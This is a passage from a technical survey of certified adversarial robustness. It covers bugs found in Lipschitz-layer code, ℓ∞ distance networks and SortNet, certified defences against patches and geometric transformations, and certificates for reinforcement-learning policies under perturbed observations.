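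A layer's guarantee applies only if the code implements the layer as the proof defines it, so Orthogonium includes automatic tests. For convolutions, the tests construct the full matrix for small images and compute all its singular values. For activations, they compute the Jacobian at sample inputs.

These tests exposed an error in the published code for the Householder activation, which reflects pairs of values. The code lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the activation's Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in sequence could stretch distances by a factor of up to 32. Boissin and colleagues mention several errors in existing code but describe only this one. They also note that the proofs for SOC assume images that wrap around at the edges, whereas the SOC code pads them with zeros. They could not easily determine how this affects the Lipschitz constant.

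Prach and colleagues found a similar problem with ECO, another Fourier-based layer, and excluded it because its released code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their network. They noticed this when the spread of values within a batch grew from layer to layer, which can't happen in a 1-Lipschitz network.

In SLL, the error came from a constant of 0.000001 that the code added to qᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. When training made qᵢ similarly small, the fraction qᵢ/(qᵢ + 0.000001) fell well below 1, which made T too small to satisfy the condition. After Kai Hu reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues retrained their networks with a corrected formula. The largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at radius 36/255, and from 51.3% to 47.1% at 108/255. The original paper reported that SLL beat AOL at both radii, but the corrected SLL is behind AOL's 49.0% at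 108/255.

Even when the code is correct, rounding errors can slightly change a layer's singular values. Orthogonium's tests allow them to differ from the target by up to 0.0001, or 0.005 for some methods. Fifty layers at the looser limit could together stretch distances by 28%, so a strict certificate needs an upper bound on each layer's actual norm.

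## Architectures built for one threat model: ℓ∞ noise, patches and geometric changes

Orthogonal layers preserve Euclidean length, so their certificates cover very little of an ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, covering the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 443/255, far above the usual 36/255. Researchers have designed networks or bounds specifically for ℓ∞ noise, stickers and rotations.

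### Distance neurons

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced this with a neuron that measures how far the input x lies from a stored vector w:

output = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

With w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, the input (0.2, 0.9) differs from w by 0.3 and 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The neuron is non-linear, so it needs no activation function.

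A network of such neurons is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ whatever its weights are:

1. If no input changes by more than ε, no difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by more than ε.
2. The largest of these differences therefore changes by at most ε, and so does the neuron's output.
3. This holds for every neuron in the layer, so the layer's output moves by at most ε in ℓ∞.
4. The next layer receives a change of at most ε, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

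Euclidean distance would not work here. If 100 neurons each move by ε, their joint output can move by 10ε in Euclidean length.

The last layer has one neuron per class, and the class with the smallest distance wins. Each class's score is the negative of its distance. A change of size ε can lower the winner's score by ε and raise the runner-up's by ε at the same time, so

certified radius = margin / 2

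At radius 8/255, an image needs a margin of more than 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes one ordinary run of the network.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues proved that these networks, though restricted to distances, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞ on a bounded region, and that a width of d + 2 is enough for d inputs. Their construction places a pyramid of slope 1 at each point of a fine grid, with its tip at the function's value there, and takes the maximum of all the pyramids.

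### Why distance networks are hard to train

In the example above, only the second input affects the output, because its difference of 0.4 is the largest. A small change to the first weight has no effect, so its gradient is zero. With thousands of inputs, almost every weight has a zero gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in an entire epoch.

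They therefore start training with the ℓp distance at p = 8, raise p to 1,000, and switch to ℓ∞ for the last epochs. Under ℓp, the gradients of the two weights in the example have the ratio (0.3/0.4)^(p − 1). This is 0.13 at p = 8, so training still updates the first weight, but it is practically zero at p = 100. The guarantee applies only after the switch to ℓ∞.

Some standard training tools also had to change. Distances are never negative, so the values drift upwards from layer to layer. The team corrects this by subtracting the mean without rescaling, as Orthogonium does. Deeper networks at first fitted their training data worse than shallow ones. To fix this, the team sets one weight of each neuron to −10 before training. The input paired with that weight then differs from its weight more than any other input does, so the neuron outputs that input plus a constant.

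Trained with a plain hinge loss and no attacks, the resulting network reached 56.80% clean and 33.30% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Replacing the last layer with a small ordinary network raised certified accuracy to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy to 50.80%. The distance layers guarantee that no feature moves by more than ε, so interval bounds only have to pass through the small network.

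### What standard Lipschitz layers cannot represent

The obvious alternative is an ordinary network in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 1. It is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but it performs badly. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explained this using Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

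Any two different Boolean vectors are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify all of them at radius 1/2. The theorem concerns functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1, such as OR, AND and majority. For each non-constant function of this kind with d inputs, there is a data set on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies every point at a radius above 1/(2d).

A short calculation gives this limit for OR. The data set contains the all-zero input, labeled 0, and the d inputs with a single 1, labeled 1.

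1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|. The changes for all d inputs therefore add up to at most 1.
2. A unit in a later layer combines earlier units with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so its d changes again add up to at most 1.
3. The lead of class 1 over class 0 is the difference between two outputs. Its d changes add up to at most 2, and at least one of them is no larger than 2/d.
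4. To classify that input and the all-zero input correctly, each with a margin of m, the lead must change by 2m. Therefore m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius m/2 is at most 1/(2d).

With 100 inputs the limit is 0.005 instead of 0.5. Neither a larger network nor a different activation function can raise it, as long as the activation acts on each unit separately.

Step 2 fails for the maximum of d inputs. When all inputs are 0, switching any one of them to 1 raises the maximum from 0 to 1, so the changes for the d inputs add up to d. A single distance neuron can compute this maximum. If every weight and the bias equal −c, its output is the largest |xᵢ + c| minus c, which equals the largest xᵢ when c is large enough. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that two layers of distance neurons can represent every Boolean function.

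GroupSort networks also contain maxima, but the usual version sorts only pairs. It needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs, which means more than 12 layers for a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers had used at most four layers because deeper networks were hard to train. On MNIST at radius 0.3, GroupSort certified 2.0% of images, compared with 92.64% for the distance network.

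The theorem applies only to ℓ∞, so it does not limit the ℓ2 networks of the previous sections. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that those networks may be expressive enough.

### SortNet

SortNet, the architecture that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built on this analysis, uses all the sorted values instead of only the largest. Each unit computes

output = wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)), with the absolute values of w adding up to at most 1

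The unit shifts its inputs by its own vector b, applies an activation such as the absolute value, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. The weights are assigned by rank, so w₁ always multiplies the largest value, whichever input it came from. Sorting two lists never increases the largest difference between their corresponding entries, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. With w = (1, 0, 0, …) and the absolute value as activation, it is a distance neuron.

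Sorting thousands of values for every unit would take too long, so the practical version fixes the weights as a geometric series, wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i − 1), which makes it possible to train without sorting. During training, the program drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of those that remain. The largest value survives with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on. The average result is therefore exactly the weighted sum.

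For ρ = 0.5 and the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the unit outputs 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. If each value is dropped with probability 0.5, the largest remaining value is 0.8 half the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0.2 an eighth of the time, and the result is 0 when all three are dropped.

The table compares these networks on CIFAR-10 with AD-CERT, which had the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU methods in the June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. "Head" means a small ordinary network at the end.

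| Network | ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance network | 60.33% / 50.94% | 56.80% / 33.30% |
| Distance network with head | 65.62% / 51.05% | 50.80% / 35.42% |
| Distance network, improved training | 60.61% / 54.12% | 54.30% / 40.06% |
| SortNet | 65.96% / 56.67% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| SortNet with head | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.13% / 39.99% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

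At 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.5 points more than any ReLU method, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher than AD-CERT's. At 2/255, it certifies 8 points less. A better verifier could not close that gap, because a PGD attack already cuts the accuracy of SortNet with a head to 57.83%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. One likely reason for the gap is that SortNet's slope limit applies everywhere in the input space and at every radius, while ReLU methods can relax their interval bounds at a small radius and leave the rest to branch-and-bound. SortNet also has only fully connected layers, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work.

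Most of the progress at 8/255 came from training. A better training procedure had already brought the plain distance network to 40.06%, and SortNet added 0.33 points. At 2/255, SortNet's advantage over that network is almost 3 points.

SortNet's speed is harder to match. It certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in about 8 seconds, and an epoch of training took 14 seconds on one graphics card. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it certified 9.54% of images at radius 1/255, with 14.79% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet at the same radius, it certified 18.18%, well below AD-CERT's 28.19%.

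### Limiting how many votes a patch can change

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a sticker, in which an attacker can set the pixels to any value. The usual threat model is one square of known size at an unknown position. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) applies interval bounds to patch attacks. Every pixel under the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. A certificate needs a separate set of bounds for each of the 784 patch positions. Computing all of them takes too much computation during training, so the training loss uses only a sample of positions.

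Voting gives a simpler guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, blank out the whole image except for a narrow vertical band. A classifier votes on the basis of this band alone, and the process repeats for every position of the band. A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the visible band. For a patch m pixels wide and a band b pixels wide, the number of such votes is at most

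m + b − 1

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands, counting those that wrap around the edge. With bands 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, the patch can change at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 votes. Suppose "dog" gets 22 votes, "cat" gets 5 and other classes share the remaining 5. In the worst case, all 8 votes move from "dog" to "cat", and "dog" still wins by 14 to 13. With 20 votes for "dog" and 6 for "cat", the same change gives 12 to 14, so there is no certificate. A certificate requires a lead of more than twice the number of votes the patch can change.

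There are few enough bands to try them all, so this method, unlike randomized smoothing, needs no sampling and gives deterministic certificates. For 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reported 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with at most 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean for interval-based training.

A convolutional network with small receptive fields similarly limits a patch's effect, but needs only a single run. Each of its final features depends on only a small square of the image, so a patch can affect only the features whose squares it overlaps. Suppose the squares are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, and the patch is a 32-by-32 square, which covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. The patch can then affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 features.

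These features contribute numbers instead of votes, so an attacker could make 36 of them large enough to outweigh the other 640. PatchGuard, by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), prevents this with masking. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero and removes the 6-by-6 window with the most evidence. This either removes the patch's evidence or limits it to no more than the removed window contained. The drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images, because small receptive fields prevent each feature from capturing an object's overall shape.

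Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, returned to band ablation but used a vision transformer, which divides an image into square tokens. The program can drop the blank tokens before running the network. A band 19 pixels wide touches at most three of the 14 columns of tokens in a 224-by-224 image, so at most 42 of the 196 tokens remain. Moving the band 8 pixels at a time also reduces the number of runs from 224 to 28. A patch 32 pixels wide can then change at most 7 of the 28 votes.

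### PatchCleanser's double masking

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), works with any image classifier, because it changes only the input. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-by-224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough, arranged in a 6-by-6 grid with steps of 33 pixels. The defence then runs as follows:

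1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If all the predictions for such a mask agree with its first one, return that class.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the majority class.

An image is certified if the classifier is right on the unaltered image under every single mask and every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to this image. The mask that covers the patch still gives the right class, because the remaining pixels are unaltered, so the 36 predictions can't all agree on a wrong class. A mask with a wrong dissenting prediction fails the second round, because adding the covering mask hides the patch and gives the right class. If the right class is the majority, step 4 returns it. Otherwise,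 the covering mask gives a dissenting prediction and passes the second round, so step 3 returns the right class.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. SortNet certifies a far smaller share of ImageNet against ℓ∞ noise. The gap reflects the threat models as much as the methods, because the patch leaves 98% of the image untouched.

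The defence runs the classifier 36 times on an image if the predictions under all 36 masks agree. Checking the certificate also requires a run for each of the 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of masks, for a total of 666 runs.

The certificate also depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% of images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. Patch attacks did slightly more harm with the defence than without it, because the classifiers often misclassified the masked signs. Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy under the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each setting had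 a single training run and the patches were all digital, but gains of more than 50 points on 2,000 test images are unlikely to be due to chance.

*CertMask* (2025) looks for masks with theoretically optimal coverage. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them. PatchCleanser's test usually fails on such images because many of its masks leave the patch visible.

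### Why pixel balls fit geometric changes badly

Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel turns the pixels along it grey, a change of about 127/255. An ℓ∞ ball that contains the shifted image must have at least that radius. But a completely grey image lies within 127.5/255 of every black-and-white image, so balls of that radius around images of different classes overlap. No classifier could be both accurate and robust at that radius, even though the shift is hardly visible.

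The images that a rotation can produce form a much smaller set. Because only the angle varies, they lie on a single curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A geometric certificate only has to cover this curve, not the rest of the ball.

### Bounding pixels over a range of angles

To rotate an image, a program traces each new pixel back to the point it came from in the original. This point usually falls between four pixels, so the program mixes their values and gives more weight to the closer ones. As the angle varies, the point moves along an arc and the weights change.

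The simplest method applies interval arithmetic to the point and its weights. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give an example in which a 3-by-3 image grows or shrinks by up to 2%. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, its two direct neighbours 0.50 and 0.53, and its diagonal neighbour 0.49. The pixel's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, the weights of the direct neighbours between 0 and 0.02, and the diagonal weight between 0 and 0.0004. Multiplying and adding gives the interval [0.53, 0.57], but the true maximum is 0.55. The interval is about twice as wide as it should be because the method lets the pixel and its neighbours have their largest weights at the same time.

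Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound each pixel by straight lines instead. Their system, DeepG, finds a lower line for one pixel of a rotated digit in three steps:

1. It samples angles φ between 0 and π/4. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that fits most closely below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
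2. This line may be too high between the samples, and at φ = 0 it certainly is, since no pixel can exceed 1. DeepG divides the range into pieces and bounds the error in each by its value at the centre plus the steepest possible slope times half the piece's width. It keeps splitting the piece with the largest bound. Here it finds an error of at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by 0.10, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

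The upper line comes from the same procedure. A verifier such as DeepPoly then receives two lines for each pixel, all depending on the same angle. Interval bounds don't capture this shared dependence, so each pixel can vary independently.

On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images in its sample, compared with 28.4% for interval bounds. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and zero. Each sample had only 100 images.

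These bounds took too long to compute for Balunović and colleagues to use them in training, so they tested other training methods on the two-pixel shifts. DeepG certified 12.0% of images after ordinary training, 46.5% after training on randomly shifted digits, 20.2% after PGD training against pixel noise, and 77.0% after training that combined shifted digits with PGD. Training against pixel noise helps because the verifier's bounds on a shifted image resemble noise around it.

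### Training on geometric bounds

Yang and colleagues returned to intervals because intervals are fast to compute. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation but not on the image, so a graphics card can compute them once and reuse them for thousands of images. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and the program skips those.

The intervals are too loose for a large range of angles, so the method divides the range into very small pieces. For rotations of up to 10° either way on CIFAR-10, each piece is 0.0002° wide, so IBP has to certify 100,000 pieces per image.

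Training on all the pieces would take too long. Certified Geometric Training (CGT) instead picks a random transformation for each batch of images and bounds the loss over a small range around it:

CGT loss = κ × loss on the transformed image + (1 − κ) × IBP loss over the small range

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. Because the transformation changes from batch to batch, the small ranges gradually cover the whole range. The table compares CGT with the earlier combination of PGD training, transformed images and DeepG. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, here as a share of all images.

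| Data and transformation | PGD and DeepG | CGT | Seconds per image, DeepG / CGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% / 86.0% | 99.1% / 94.2% | 19.12 / 0.00045 |
| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels | 99.1% / 77.0% | 99.2% / 89.8% | 367.82 / 0.0090 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% / 65.0% | 80.5% / 63.2% | 78.18 / 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | 68.5% / 39.0% | 70.1% / 51.0% | 18.92 / 0.263 |

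DeepG's certified figures come from 100 images, while CGT's come from full test sets of 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, CGT certified 65% of DeepG's 100 images, the same share as DeepG. CGT was faster there, and its clean accuracy was 9 points higher.

CGT was also the first deterministic method to go beyond CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a wide residual network reached 32.2% clean and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5°. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict steering angles from road images that might be rotated by up to 2°. Ordinary training gave an average error of 6.07° but no useful guarantee, since the certified range of steering angles was 180° wide. CGT reduced the average error to 5.36° and the average width of the certified range to 5.43°. Ordinary training with dropout had a lower average error than CGT, at 4.85°, but gave no useful guarantee.

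### Super-DeepG

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, April 2026) made DeepG's straight-line bounds fast enough to compete with intervals. The best lower line for a set of samples must touch at least one of them, because otherwise the line could be raised. The paper's method, Super-DeepG, therefore tries each sample as the touching point and computes the best slope from a formula instead of solving an optimisation program. It also divides the range into equal pieces from the start, so a graphics card can process all the pieces and pixels at once.

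For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the time per image fell from 210.72 seconds to 0.40, a factor of 526. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an older processor without a graphics card. On the CIFAR-10 network that DeepG had certified for rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified the same 65% of images. The interval method of Yang and colleagues never certified more than 23% on that network, however finely it divided the range. On a network trained with CGT, the two methods certified almost the same share. As with IBP on pixel noise, intervals work well mainly on networks trained for them.

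Super-DeepG also revises the result for the MNIST rotations in the table, where DeepG certified 86% of images with the rotation range divided into 6° pieces. With 1° pieces, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certify 98% of images on the same network, which is every image it classifies correctly. CGT's apparent lead on this task therefore came from DeepG's coarse division of the range, and training on geometric bounds was unnecessary.

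It is less clear whether larger images need such training. On a TinyImageNet network with no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, at 3.73 seconds per image, compared with 13.1% for CGT's seven-layer network. But the networks differ, and the 18% comes from only 100 images, so its sampling error is about 4 points. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG handles only classification so far, and runway detection would also require bounds on the runway's predicted position in the image.

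## Policies certified against perturbed observations

A classifier makes one prediction per image, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. A small error in one observation can therefore lead the agent into situations it would not otherwise have reached. Reinforcement learning trains an agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, such as one game. The policy is usually a neural network, so the bounds from earlier sections apply to each of its decisions, but proving a guarantee about the whole episode is much harder.

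### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the usual threat model. At each step, an adversary shows the agent another state from a permitted set B(s), usually an ℓ∞ ball, instead of the true state s. The agent chooses its action from this false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state, just as an error in a car's GPS reading doesn't change the car's actual position.

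An adversary of this kind changes which policies are good. In an example from the paper, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Action 2 is right in state 1, and action 1 is right in states 2 and 3. Rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so a policy that always takes the right action has a value of 100. If the adversary can make any state look like any other, it can trick this policy into taking the wrong action every time, reducing its value to 0.

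Choosing at random has a value of 50 from every state, because the observation doesn't affect the choice. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, where the agent stays stuck. No policy here is best from every starting state, whereas an ordinary decision process always has such a policy.

An action certificate proves that the agent would choose the same action for every observation in B(s). A reward certificate proves a lower bound on the total reward, whatever the adversary does at each step.

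### Proving that an action is stable

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates each action's value, the total future reward expected after taking it, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If the lower bound on that value exceeds the upper bounds for all other actions, no permitted perturbation of the observation can change the choice.

Suppose an agent in a game like Pong sees the ball at height x₁ = 0.8 and its paddle at x₂ = 0.3. Its network computes

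h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

value of "up" = 1 + h₁ − h₂

value of "down" = 1 − h₁ + h₂

Without a perturbation, "up" is worth 1.5 and "down" 0.5. Interval bounds give the following ranges when the adversary can shift both heights.

| ℓ∞ radius | x₁ − x₂ | Value of "up" | Value of "down" | "Up" certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.3, 0.7] | [1.3, 1.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | Yes |
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.9] | [1.1, 1.9] | [0.1, 0.9] | Yes |
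| 0.3 | [−0.1, 1.1] | [0.9, 2.1] | [−0.1, 1.1] | No |

At radius 0.3, the agent can make the wrong choice. If it sees the ball at 0.5 and the paddle at 0.6, it scores "up" at 0.9 and "down" at 1.1, so it chooses "down".

### Training for stable actions

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss. For a DQN, the penalty is the largest lead that any other action could have over the preferred one within B(s), and it stops falling once the preferred action is ahead by a small margin. A convex relaxation bounds this lead from above. Continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, nearly always change a little with the observation, so for them the penalty limits the size of the change.

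They justified the penalty with a theorem. The adversary can lower a policy's value by at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × largest reward × largest shift in action probabilities

where γ is the weight of a reward one step ahead. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor before the shift is 19,802, but no policy can be worth more than 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about 0.5%. It gives a reason to train for stable actions but hardly ever a useful reward certificate.

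RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, penalises overlap between the intervals for different actions. For a DQN, each alternative action adds

value gap × max(0, its upper bound − lower bound of the action taken + half the value gap)

The value gap is the difference between the two actions' values without perturbation. In the Pong example it is 1, so the penalty is 0 at radius 0.1, 0.3 at radius 0.2 and 0.7 at radius 0.3. The extra half-gap keeps pushing the intervals apart even after the action has a certificate. Multiplying by the gap makes the penalty small when two actions are almost equally good and swapping them would do little harm. For continuous actions, RADIAL instead minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under perturbation.

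As with classifiers, it matters whether a policy is trained with bounds or attacks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a DQN on Pong with PGD in place of the relaxation. It still scored the maximum of 21 under attack at radius 1/255, but the verifier could not certify any of its actions, whereas it certified every action of the DQN trained with the relaxation.

For continuous actions, the results were mixed, and none of the rewards is certified. In six of eight tests, searching for bad observations during training gave higher rewards under the strongest attack than bounding their effect with the relaxation, but on an inverted pendulum bounding earned 1,000 and searching earned 423. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the strongest attack at radius 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. An agent trained with the relaxation earned 6,401 without attacks and 4,690 under the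 strongest one, while an agent trained by search earned 6,624 and 6,074.

### Why certified actions don't certify the reward

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and earns the same reward. The Pong agent's score of 21 is therefore certified, but only for the starting positions tested.

This argument fails if even one action is uncertified. The adversary may use that action to steer the agent into states that never occur in the clean episode, where the certificates from that episode don't apply. A proof then has to cover every action that the bounds allow. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences.

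Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a shortcut called the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds allow, so it needs only one run of the episode. The result is an estimate, not a lower bound, because another action may lead to a lower total reward. On shortened episodes of Freeway, a road-crossing game, the estimate was too high in 3 of 40 episodes at two of the five radii tested.

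The table gives their results for four Atari games at ℓ∞ radius 1/255, averaged over 20 runs. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' relaxation-based agent. Only the last column contains certificates.

| Game | Agent | Clean reward | Reward under PGD | Greedy worst case (estimate) | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
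| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

On RoadRunner, PGD attacks hardly hurt SA-DQN, but the greedy estimate is zero. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because loose bounds can allow actions that no real observation would trigger. The true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300. On Pong, more than a tenth of RADIAL's actions lack a certificate, but this doesn't lower the greedy estimate.

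PGD is also a weak test here because it is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse. On Freeway, it slightly raised RADIAL's average score.

### Estimating the worst-case value

An agent can be in danger even if its actions are fairly stable. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good without an attack, but near the bomb even a tiny change of direction is disastrous.

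Their method, WocaR-RL, therefore trains a second network to estimate each action's value under the worst attack:

worst-case value = expected [reward now + γ × lowest worst-case value among the actions the adversary can trigger next]

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has two possible actions, with worst-case values of 10 and −50. If the adversary can make the policy choose either one, the current action's worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44. If bounds on the policy rule out the bad action, that value rises to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Training favours actions with high worst-case values. It also penalises unstable actions more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most.

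In theory, the formula gives the exact worst case, or a lower bound on it if a convex relaxation includes actions that the adversary can't trigger. In practice, WocaR-RL provides no reward certificate, because a network learns the values from past experience and can get them wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-RL, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist, where their clean rewards were 1,220, 1,245 and 1,178 respectively. Under PGD attacks at radius 3/255, all three still earned at least 1,176. A stronger attack, which uses reinforcement learning to find damaging perturbations, reduced their rewards to 754, 489 and 508.

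### Bounding the reward of a whole episode

A reward certificate has to cover the environment as well as the policy. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, handle this by training a model that predicts the next state and reward. Their method, CAROL, passes a box of possible states through the policy and the model, step by step. (Abstract interpretation is the general name for computing with such sets in place of single values.)

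In the example, the state starts at 1, the agent's action equals the state it observes, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. Both the reward and the average next state equal the current state plus the action.

1. The agent observes a value in [0.5, 1.5] and takes an action in the same range.
2. The reward and the next state therefore both lie in [1.5, 2.5].
3. The next observation and action lie in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5].
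4. The total reward lies in [4, 8], compared with 6 without an adversary.

The certified reward is 4. During training, CAROL penalises the gap between the clean reward and this certified lower bound whenever the gap exceeds a chosen limit. Because the learned model is imperfect, CAROL also widens the box at each step by the model's measured error.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. The table compares it with MBPO, the method it builds on, and with continuous-action versions of the two earlier methods. Each cell gives two uncertified figures, the clean reward and then the reward under an attack that changes the action as much as possible.

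| Robot and ℓ∞ radius | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

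Yang and colleagues computed the certificates at radius 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the radii in the table. CAROL had higher certified rewards than the other methods, but its bounds were no longer useful by 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah. A full episode on these robots can last 1,000 steps.

### How errors build up over time

Bounds can become useless over a long episode even when the policy is stable. Suppose the next state is the current state plus the action, and the agent always tries to move halfway back to zero, using an observation that may be off by up to 0.5. The next state is then within 0.25 of half the current state. The true range of states never becomes wider than 1.

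Interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as independent, so it combines the highest state with the weakest correction. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the computed range by 1.5 and adds 0.5. The range is about 57 wide after ten steps and about 3,300 after twenty.

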